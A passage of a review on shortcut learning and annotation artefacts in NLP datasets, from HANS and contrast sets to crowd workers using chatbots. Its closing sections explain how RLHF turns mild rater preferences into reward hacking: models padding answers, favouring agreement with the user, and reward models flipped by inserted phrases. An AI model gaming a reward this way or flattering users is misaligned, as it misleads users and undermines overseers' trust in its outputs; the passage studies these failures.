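Newer models do better on HANS. BERT scores about 52% after training on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa, a model of similar design, reaches 74.5% after the same training in *UNMASK*. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) prompted GPT-4o to do the task without training it on any examples, and it scored 82%. Recent models can still do badly after training on the flawed data. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI were right on only 39.2% and 45.1% of the pairs without entailment when trained without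 the paper's remedy. The training data may not be the whole reason for these lower scores, since the models also differ from GPT-4o.

A higher HANS score can also come from a new bias. When Min and colleagues added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The outlines exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "no entailment" more often, which helps on HANS because its difficult pairs are the ones without entailment.

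### Mirrored arguments

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

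BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training. When BERT was given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appears in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64% of the examples. In those examples, choosing the assumption with "not" is right 61% of the time.

To remove such cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each argument with the opposite claim. When the claim becomes "Google *is* a harmful monopoly", the assumption that was wrong before becomes the right one. Both versions offer the same two assumptions, so a model that uses only the assumptions will choose the same one twice and be right exactly once, scoring 50% however many cues it has learned. On this test, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

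Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That goes a little too far, because a claim and its opposite often differ by a single "not", and a model that followed the argument but overlooked that word in the claim would also score 50%. But the result does show that the original 77% is not evidence of understanding.

### Small edits by experts

Mirroring works only for tasks where reversing one part reverses the answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts, usually the people who made the dataset, take a test example and make small edits that each change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

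In one original example, the passage describes a man called Tom as an alcoholic, the question is how often he drinks, and "every other night" is a likely answer. In the edited passage, Tom has very healthy habits, which makes the same answer unlikely. The question and answer are unchanged, so any cue in their wording that predicted the original label now predicts the wrong one.

The researchers edited examples from ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, for instance from 93.8% to 84.2% on film reviews and from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP, a benchmark of numerical questions. Some DROP edits made questions harder by adding reasoning steps, but the model did even worse on edits that changed the order of events (47.3, compared with 67.5 for added steps). On four of the other datasets, the researchers tested themselves on examples that colleagues had edited,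 and their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points.

They also measured consistency, which is how often a model is right on an original and all its edited versions. BERT's consistency on the film reviews was 77.8%. Each review has one edited version with the opposite label, so a model that gives both the same answer is right on exactly one. If the edited reviews were typical of the test set, the three scores imply that BERT gave the same answer to both versions of about 22% of the reviews and almost never got both wrong. Nearly all of its mistakes would then be failures to change its answer when an edit changed the label.

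A contrast set does not identify which cue the model followed instead of doing the task. Gardner and colleagues point out that good results are also weaker evidence than bad ones, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

### Planting a cue in the training data

Researchers who plant a cue themselves know what to test for, and they can vary how common or reliable the cue is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small language models to classify film reviews, putting negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case in a chosen share of the training examples. When trained without the cue, the Llama model classified 93.2% of unaltered reviews correctly and the Gemma model 91.8%. When 99% of the training examples had the cue, these scores fell to 49.0% and 60.2%.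 Even when 90% had it, the models scored 14 and 17 points lower on unaltered reviews than on reviews with the cue.

The unaltered reviews were probably a biased test, because the dataset's text is already in lower case. A model that has learned to treat lower case as positive would call every unaltered review positive and get about half of them right, as Llama did. Singh's other planted cue, "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones, avoids this problem because unaltered reviews have neither label. It did less damage, and Gemma still scored 84.2% on unaltered reviews when 99% of the training examples had the cue.

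Singh also strengthened a natural cue by selecting MultiNLI examples so that high word overlap predicted entailment up to 99% of the time. The two models still scored 81% and 82% on a test set where overlap and label were unrelated. A planted cue may exaggerate the harm a natural one would do, because capital letters are uniform and easy to detect, while overlap varies in degree and is somewhat related to the task. The comparison is inexact because the models in the overlap experiment also had five times as many training examples.

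A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could easily recover the speaker label even in Gemma, where the label did little harm. Finding a cue inside a model therefore does not show that the model depends on it. Singh's suggested check, whether the direction in the activations that encodes the cue lines up with the one that encodes the correct answer, does not reliably predict the harm either. In Llama, the two directions were almost unrelated for the speaker label, yet test scores with and without the cue differed by about 30 points. For word overlap, the directions were somewhat aligned and the difference was about 15 points.

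How much a model relies on an added cue also depends on the type of network. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added position and brightness cues to images. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, made almost no use of the real content when they weren't given each patch's position. Convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, were more resistant to the cues when trained at a low learning rate.

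### A reliable note beside the right answer

Developers sometimes leave notes in training data, such as a quality rating or a reward model's score. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested what happens when such a note always marks the correct answer. They trained three open language models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on 8,000 correctly labelled multiple-choice questions about common sense. For a question such as "What is 2+2?", "(Reward: 5)" would appear beside the option 4 and "(Reward: 0)" beside every other option.

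When Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time, compared with 12 to 16% for models trained on the same questions without notes. When the researchers removed the notes, the models trained with them still answered 72 to 78% of the questions correctly, so a test without notes would hardly have revealed the problem. A nonsense word, "Florp", had the same effect as "reward".

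In another experiment, Jia and Wu used mathematics questions and varied how often the note was right. The rate at which models followed a misleading note reached its halfway point when the note had been right in about 86 to 94% of the training examples. Models trained with a note that was right only half the time could answer 81 to 87% of the questions without it. The models thus switched to following the note roughly when it became more reliable than their own answers, as a learner that weighs clues by their log-odds would. Jia and Wu suggest simplicity bias as an explanation but did not measure how simple either rule was.

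When the notes in training were perfectly reliable, accuracy on the mathematics questions without notes dropped to between 32 and 41%. The common-sense questions showed no such drop, and the reason is unclear because the training differed in several ways.

A few examples with notes were enough to make the models somewhat dependent on them. In one run, about 61 of 6,000 training questions had notes. When the notes then pointed to wrong options, Gemma answered 48% of the questions correctly and Qwen 50%, compared with 82% and 67% for versions trained without notes. Telling models to ignore the notes barely helped when they had trained on notes throughout. They still followed the misleading note on 97% and 100% of the questions.

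These results are harder to interpret because of one control: a Qwen model trained on general instructions, which had never seen the notes in training, followed a misleading "(Reward: 5)" on 59.7% of the questions. A high reward beside an option is a natural hint, and training on questions without notes may teach a model to ignore it. Part of the effect may therefore be a tendency the model already had and the training did not remove. This explanation is less convincing for "Florp", which has no obvious meaning. Jia and Wu also did not measure how often real training data contain such notes, or how reliable those notes are.

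### Finding cues to test

Researchers studying a natural dataset need some way of deciding which cues to change. Attribution methods can suggest candidates by giving each word or pixel a score for its contribution to a particular answer. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls. Another, called integrated gradients, starts from a blank input $x'$ and moves gradually to the real input $x$, adding up how strongly the model's output $F$ responds to each part $i$ along the way:

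$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The scores $a_i$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the blank one.

Attribution scores can miss a cue. Suppose a hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "never", and either word is enough to make the model answer "contradiction". Deleting only one of them does not change the answer, so the deletion method gives both a score near zero. A high score for "not" does not establish that the model used a shortcut either, because the word often does change the correct answer. Word overlap is even harder to detect, since a high score for "actor" does not show whether the word mattered because it appeared in both sentences. Researchers can use attribution to find possible cues, but they still have to edit the input to test them.

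An automatic method from 2022 compares attributions across datasets, which can expose a cue that is missing from one of them. *UNMASK* points out that datasets made with similar instructions often share their artefacts. It instead shows a language model training examples without their labels and has it propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The model proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the method kept ten that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

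GPT-4o then edits examples to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. To remove a negation, for instance, it might replace "is not awake" with "is asleep". The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

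BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns by this standard, and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the code defined overlap. This experiment changed the overlap itself, so it provides evidence that HANS could not. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. Three other patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

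The pattern with the strongest statistical association, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both models. The paper takes this as a sign that a strong association need not lead to a shortcut. The evidence for this is weak, because removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so it probably failed because there were too few examples for the effect to reach significance.

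The method also found no shortcuts in two sets of film reviews. Words such as "excellent" strongly predicted the label, but replacing them without changing the reviewer's opinion moved BERT's answers by less than one point on average. This result fits Eisenstein's objection to treating every predictive word as an artefact, because words like "excellent" express the opinion the model is supposed to detect.

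Editing can introduce errors. In an audit of 100 edits that the second model had accepted, six had changed the correct label. If 6% of all edits did this, even a model that made no mistakes could score up to six points lower on the edited text, which is above the three-point threshold. The drops for word overlap are far too large to explain this way, but faulty edits could account for most of the drop of just under seven points for some of the weaker patterns. When an example contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect of each one may include the effects of the others. If edited text has a recognisable style, a model may also react to that style.

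### Shortcuts or memorised tests

A large language model's original training data may have included a public benchmark. If the model still answers correctly after an experimenter damages the questions, it may have memorised them, or it may be using cues that survived the damage. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) set out to separate these two explanations.

They deleted whole classes of words from both sentences. Without its nouns, the hypothesis "The museum never opened" becomes "The never opened", which keeps the cue "never" but loses most of the meaning. They then calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

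$$R=100\cdot\frac{\text{score after deletion}-\text{chance}}{\text{original score}-\text{chance}}.$$

With three labels, a model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its advantage over guessing. On MultiNLI, systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of that advantage when the nouns were removed. They kept only 14 to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool strong models and so had less reason to rely on obvious cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar amounts on both, 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

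Memorisation does not explain this difference well. The researchers searched a large public collection of training text and found a larger share of ANLI's premises there than of MultiNLI's, up to 72% in one part of ANLI compared with 21% for MultiNLI. They also compared the examples whose premises they found with those whose premises they did not find, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of damage. Only seven comparisons showed a clear difference, when about four would be expected by chance, and the seven did not all point in the same direction. The search detected only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrases.

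For a more direct test, they assembled 368 new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Language models that were not part of the test wrote the hypotheses for 316 of them. For 168 of these, the models followed MultiNLI's original instructions and examples, and for the other 148, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Each of the remaining 52 pairs combined an earlier and a later version of the same Wikipedia sentence. Volunteers checked all the labels.

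None of the eight language models could have memorised these pairs, but all eight showed the pattern that shortcuts would produce. When the nouns were removed, each model kept more of its advantage on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the pairs written to avoid cues (37 to 57%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then kept only nouns and verbs, which reduces the museum example to "museum opened" and removes the cue. The result reversed in all seven models tested this way (all but Grok 4.7), which kept 42 to 59% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74% on the pairs written to avoid cues.

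With the sentences intact, the models correctly labelled 93 to 98% of the pairs that lacked the usual cues. They could evidently draw the inferences without those cues, and used the cues when deletions had removed better evidence. This reliance is milder than BERT's on HANS, where the model followed the overlap even with the full sentences available.

Two weaknesses of the new pairs are that most have a label from only one volunteer and that the hypotheses written to avoid cues are longer on average. Extra length might make a sentence harder to interpret without its nouns, but it would not readily explain why the order reversed when the cue words were removed instead.

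## Studies of the people who write, label and rate the data

An experiment on a model can show that it relies on a cue, but not how the cue got into the data. The finished sentences in a dataset such as SNLI are, on their own, weak evidence about the cause. Comparing what people write under different instructions and recording who wrote each example provide better evidence.

### Right and wrong endings by the same writer

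The story cloze task tests common sense by having a system read the first four sentences of a story and choose between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending she finds this charming and gives him another chance, while in the wrong one he is happy about the rejection. For each story, one Mechanical Turk worker wrote both endings, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer.

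Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found that a classifier could still identify the right ending more often than chance without seeing the story. They trained a logistic regression on single endings, using the ending's length, short sequences of letters, and word sequences in which each noun, verb, adjective and adverb was replaced by its part of speech. It correctly labelled 64.5% of 3,742 test endings as right or wrong, where guessing would give 50%. When it could compare the two endings of a story, it chose the right one 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points behind the best published system. The makers of the task had tried nine simple methods, and all had scored close to chance.

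Each difference was small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings more often began with a name and more often used negative words such as "hates", while right endings more often contained "and" or finished with a past-tense verb.

The classifier was also 68.5% accurate at telling right endings from the endings of stories that other workers had written from start to finish. People finishing their own story wrote longer last sentences, averaging 11 words, and used more exclamation marks. The official training set contained only complete stories, so a system trained on it was tested on endings from a different writing task.

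Schwartz and colleagues suggest that inventing a wrong ending puts the writer in a different state of mind, much as lying does, but they did not measure this. Some of the cues have a simpler explanation. A wrong ending has to clash with the story, which is easy to achieve by reversing how a character feels. The word "hates" would then reflect what workers chose to write about more than their style. It would still be a construction artefact, because it comes from the request for a wrong ending.

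Instructions may prevent this. COPA, another test of common sense, required its writers to keep their answers brief and avoid names and slang, and the story classifier scored only 53.2% on it. But COPA has just 1,000 examples, and nobody collected a version without those instructions for comparison.

### Habits of individual writers

The story cloze design controls for writers' personal habits, but most datasets do not, and a few workers often write most of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that record who wrote each example. They first trained BERT with and without a code identifying the writer. They then trained it without the examples of five less prolific writers, tested it on those examples, and compared the result with that on a random test set of the same size. They did this for five such groups in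 each dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without the writer's code | Accuracy with it | Change on groups of new writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

A code doesn't reveal the answer by itself. It helps only in combination with a writer's habit, such as making the correct choice the longest. The gain on CommonsenseQA is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant.

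A model can often identify who wrote an example without being given the writer's ID. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA, and its F1 scores for them ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Its F1 was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI's writers.

The drops in score on questions from new writers are less precise than they look, because each group of writers wrote few questions. The smallest group in OpenBookQA wrote about 44, so chance alone could move its score by seven or eight points. But all five OpenBookQA groups showed a large drop, which chance is unlikely to explain.

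New writers might also just write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were just harder, a few extra examples should have made little difference. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MultiNLI. They conclude that the model had adapted to each writer's language. It may also have learned the subjects the writer kept returning to, and this experiment can't distinguish the two effects.

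Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. This would expose habits particular to individual writers, but not those that most writers share. If nearly everyone uses "no" and "never" to write contradictions, for example, new writers will too. On MultiNLI, testing with new writers lowers accuracy only slightly, yet Gururangan and colleagues could correctly label more than half of the hypotheses without the premises.

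### Habits copied from the instructions

Workers may share a habit because they have all read the same instructions. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in natural language processing to write questions for two of the 14 benchmarks they studied, with and without the sample questions from the instructions. For questions about how long events last, 68% began with "How long" when the students had seen samples and 38% when they had not. For questions that require working out whom or what a text refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with samples and 8% without. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without samples.

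The samples evidently influenced the students, but the 38% shows that "How long" is also a natural way to ask about duration. Each percentage comes from a few dozen questions, and graduate students may copy more or less than people paid by the task.

The survey of the benchmarks is weaker evidence of copying. In MultiRC, a set of reading questions, only one of the seven sample questions begins with "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", but 38% of the training questions do. Many workers were probably just asking questions in the usual way. Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, and that each benchmark's pattern matches its own instructions. They acknowledge that they had no natural questions of comparable difficulty to show how common the patterns would be otherwise.

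They also conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the patterns, but the results differ by model. After training on all the data, the smaller version of the language model T5 scored 5.2 points lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, averaged over six benchmarks, while the larger version scored 1.4 points lower. For another model, BART, the gap was 4.9 points at both sizes.

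### Making workers use an unlikely word

In *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Han, Kim and Oh tried to stop workers on the SNLI writing task from reusing the same words for a given label, such as contradiction. Their abstract describes the method as forbidding the words that most reveal the label, but in the experiment workers had to include a word that earlier workers had rarely used for that label. If "outdoors" rarely appeared in contradictions, a worker might have to write a contradiction containing "outdoors".

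Fifteen workers wrote hypotheses in the ordinary way, and another fifteen wrote them under the new rule. Each worker wrote one hypothesis per label for the same 15 premises. Han and colleagues then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers scored 18.9 points above chance on the ordinary hypotheses and 9.7 points above chance on the constrained ones.

The rule raised the average time for all 45 sentences from about 24 minutes to 53 and cut average pay from $12.57 to $6.76 an hour, although the constrained workers received a slightly larger fee. Four of them said some sentences had felt impossible to write. When a third group could choose from five unlikely words, the job took 38 minutes and the classifiers scored 11.1 points above chance, a score not clearly different from the one with a single word.

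The rule did not remove all the cues. Classifiers trained on the ordinary sentences still scored 7.6 points above chance on the constrained ones, perhaps because workers kept the same sentence structures.

Han and colleagues report a highly significant reduction, but their test treats 100 repeated training runs per condition as independent, even though all the runs used sentences by the same fifteen people. A few unusual writers could have affected the comparison. With only 675 sentences per condition, the classifiers could learn just the strongest cues. On the full SNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier scores more than 30 points above chance, so a large constrained dataset would probably show more than 9.7 points. The required words would have to keep changing, because a word that everyone must use for the same label would become a new cue. The trial did not test whether training on the constrained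 sentences would improve a model's performance on other data.

### Workers who use language models

All these trials assume that workers write the text themselves. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some workers have had a language model write it. Their text then contains patterns typical of the model, and if they use the model more for one label than for another, those patterns can reveal the label.

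Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made a widely quoted early estimate of how much text from crowd workers is machine-written. Around 1 June 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an older study and on summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, then applied it to the new ones. It classified between 33% and 46% of these as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold.

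The estimate rests on 46 summaries by 44 workers, so even the lower figure could plausibly be anything from 20% to 45%. Records of the workers' typing give the estimate some support. At its stricter setting, the classifier classified all five summaries typed without pasting as human. It classified ten of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract as machine-written. But summarising a technical text is tedious for a person and easy for a language model, so the task was likely to produce a high figure.

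A month later, 168 workers on Prolific, a platform designed for research, did the same task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that between 33% and 35% of them used language models. A follow-up trial with 720 workers tested ways of preventing this. With no precautions, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when workers were asked directly not to use language models and saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text. It was 15.8% when workers got the same request and copy and paste was disabled. A gentler request to write in their own words made little difference.

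Workers did not reliably disclose that they had used a model when asked. Of 31 who had left strong evidence of doing so, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.

The summaries judged machine-written kept more of the abstract's key terms than the others did (40.1% against 31.2%), but they were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% against 27.1%. Using a language model may therefore help a researcher who only needs good summaries, but it reduces the variety that workers were hired to supply if the summaries are meant for training a model on human writing. Preventing its use also had a drawback, because people who had seen the direct request and apparently wrote their own summaries kept fewer key terms.

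### Newer estimates

More recent figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants reported using language models to answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford's business school, the survey covered about 800 Prolific users, about two thirds of whom said they had never done so. The 34% therefore seems to describe people who have ever used a model this way, and the share in any one study could be far lower.

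Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured model use in one survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using a model, who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted an answer to every open question. In the basic five-minute version, they flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and over 80% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

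Nobody knows which of those answers a language model wrote. Xu and Malkin note that some of the Mechanical Turk workers who admitted using one may have been clicking at random. A few people may have written their answers in another program. Comparing answers over time helps with false alarms, since answers from before ChatGPT are very unlikely to come from a chatbot. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven surveys and reports a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those run after 2022.

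In the drone survey, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. Most flagged participants described the shape of a red ball as "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". On a question about how drone operators should handle data, flagged answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others.

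Language models may not account for all of the differences between the flagged participants and the others. Judging by the percentages, about 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the others were on Prolific, so any comparison between the groups is also a comparison between platforms. The difference in platform may explain why the flagged group did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91%) that current chatbots answer easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged participants used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

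AI agents that complete an entire survey seem to have been rare so far. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of them on nearly every platform. Mechanical Turk was the exception at 16%, and those responses probably came from older scripted bots. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which recruited through Prolific and used attention and timing checks, cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Such a check may stop working as agents get better at interpreting video.

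### What researchers do about it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed machine-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. More than half of the 44 had removed the answers from their data, but 13.6% had kept them without marking them.

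The warning signs they relied on are not equally reliable. Nearly two thirds had looked for unusually fast completion, but the flagged participants in Xu and Malkin's survey tended to take longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. Keystroke records are more direct evidence. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flags pasted text and answers with far fewer keystrokes than their length requires. Researchers used it with 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. Someone who retyped a chatbot's answer would get past the tool, but would save little effort.

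Disabling paste removes this evidence as well as the convenience of pasting, and in Xu and Malkin's trial it led to lower-quality data on Mechanical Turk. A polite request takes little effort to add. None of the 50 Prolific participants who saw one were flagged, compared with four of 50 who did not, but that difference could easily be chance. The choice of platform mattered far more than anything else Xu and Malkin tried.

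### From a mild preference to a strong reward

People who only rate answers don't put their own wording into the data, but their preferences still shape it. To train a reward model on their choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry rule, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, explain. The model gives each answer a single number, its reward $r$, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

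$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the answers people chose get high probabilities.

Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one 100 words longer than the other, and choose the longer one 55% of the time. To match this, the reward model must give the longer answer a reward higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A preference of this size is realistic, since it is close to the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found among annotators. If the reward keeps rising by 0.20 for every 100 words, an answer with 500 extra words gains 1.0, and the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

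Developers then train a language model to earn high rewards. The usual objective, given by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is to make the average reward as high as possible while subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty has a weight, $\beta$. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

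$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=0.1$ and the original model gives the shorter and the longer answer equally often, the reward difference of 0.20 becomes an exponent of 2. The new model then gives the longer answer $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often as the shorter one. It chooses the longer answer 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 55% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, it would choose the longer answer 98% of the time.

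The same calculation works for a range of lengths. If the original answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and length is the only thing that affects the reward, the new average is about 500 words. Even if the raters' preference for longer answers kept growing at the same rate, they would choose a 500-word answer over a 300-word one only 60% of the time. A real training run may stop before reaching this solution, but it moves towards it.

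The preference for longer answers may also not hold at greater lengths. People who slightly prefer 400 words to 300 may be annoyed by 1,200, and if the comparisons include few answers that long, the reward model has little data from which to learn this. Wang and colleagues argue that strong training pushes a language model towards answers unlike most of those the reward model has seen, where superficial features dominate the score.

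### Agreement with the user

A reward model can learn to reward agreement even if no rater likes flattery. Suppose every prompt contains a claim by the user, the claim is correct in 90% of cases, and raters always choose the correct answer. If one answer in each pair agrees with the user and the other disagrees, the agreeing answer wins 90% of the time. A reward model that can't check the claims will give agreement a reward of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, which is eleven times the reward for 100 extra words. When the user is wrong, the model will still predict a 90% chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer, though they would never choose it.

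Raters who like agreement would add to a reward model's bias towards it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that how often raters reward agreement differs between datasets, so the bias may depend heavily on which comparisons the model's developers used.

### Current reward models

These problems persisted in 2026. Wang and colleagues describe wordiness, excessive formatting, politeness and agreement as examples of the most common form of reward hacking (earning a higher reward without doing the task better). They add that replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem, because the reward then reflects the judge's biases. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute the overemphasis on length and style to inconsistent raters combined with neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts.

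In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models scored jargon more highly than people did. This is more direct evidence that part of the exaggeration happens in the reward model, before anyone uses it to train a language model.

Small additions to an answer can also reverse a reward model's choice. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The reward model at first preferred the better answer, 2 August 1776, to 4 July. It switched to 4 July after the researchers added a sentence to the better answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the other calling it helpful and safe. In another example, rewording two replies to someone who enjoys getting drunk made the model prefer the reply that encouraged the drinking.

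These examples show that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. The researchers chose which words to reword by measuring their influence on the reward, and kept rewording until the preference changed. The warning is also a questionable test of a shortcut. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* assumes that people would still prefer the first answer, but someone who doesn't know the date might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning.

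### When a longer answer is a better one

Length is sometimes a sign of quality. A longer answer about a medicine may mention a side effect that a shorter one leaves out. If raters care only about completeness, and the longer answer is more complete in 70% of pairs, a reward model that always picks the longer answer will predict their choices correctly 70% of the time. The raters have made no mistake in this case, and length predicts their choices because longer answers are usually more complete.

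Length stops being a reliable sign of completeness when a language model trains on the reward. The model can lengthen an answer by adding useful details or by repeating itself, and repetition is easier. The link between length and completeness then weakens because the reward model relied on it. Length meets the definition of a construction artefact because it predicts the raters' choices in the dataset but no longer does so reliably in use.

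One way to separate length from quality is to change only the length. According to Yang and colleagues, a reward model's output should not depend on features that don't affect the true quality of an answer. This condition is easy to apply in mathematics, where padding a correct solution leaves it correct, but harder to apply to open questions, where almost any added sentence gives the reader something, if only a clearer explanation.

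When people judge the same edited pairs as a reward model, researchers don't have to decide in advance what counts as quality. If people also prefer the longer version, the model has learned something about their taste, and only the part of its preference that exceeds theirs needs explaining. This comparison let Bharadwaj and colleagues distinguish the reward models' preference for lists, which people shared, from the models' excessive preference for jargon. People's quick judgements can still differ from what helps someone who has to use the answer.

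Other researchers try to separate quality from length inside the reward model. Yang and colleagues describe ODIN, a 2024 method that calculates one part of the reward for quality and another for length. A developer has to know in advance which feature to separate. The separation may also remove too much, because if complete answers really are longer, a quality score with no relation to length will undervalue completeness.

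Yang and colleagues' own method, which needs no list of suspect features, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, and training changes that part until the predictor fails. This is meant to put length and flattery in the part not used for the reward. They report that their rewards depend less on both.

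It is not clear that the method always sorts features this way. Its only information about quality is which answers people chose. If length helps predict those choices, training favours keeping it in the part that determines the reward, as it would a real sign of quality. The method also limits how much information that part can hold, but length requires very little.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual measure of a reward model, has the same weakness. If the raters favoured long or agreeable answers, a reward model that ignores length and agreement will predict their choices less accurately than one that shares their bias. HH-RLHF, which Yang and colleagues used for their dialogue experiments, is one of the datasets in which raters often rewarded answers that validated the user.

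## Training in simulation and testing on real data

Simulated data contains the simulator's errors and omissions rather than the writing habits and tastes of crowd workers. To find out how much these errors and omissions matter, researchers can train one model on simulated data, another of the same design on real data, and a third on both, then test all three on real data that none has seen. If the model trained on simulated data does worse than the one trained on real data, the difference is the performance lost by relying on simulation alone. If the model trained on both does best, the simulated data helped.

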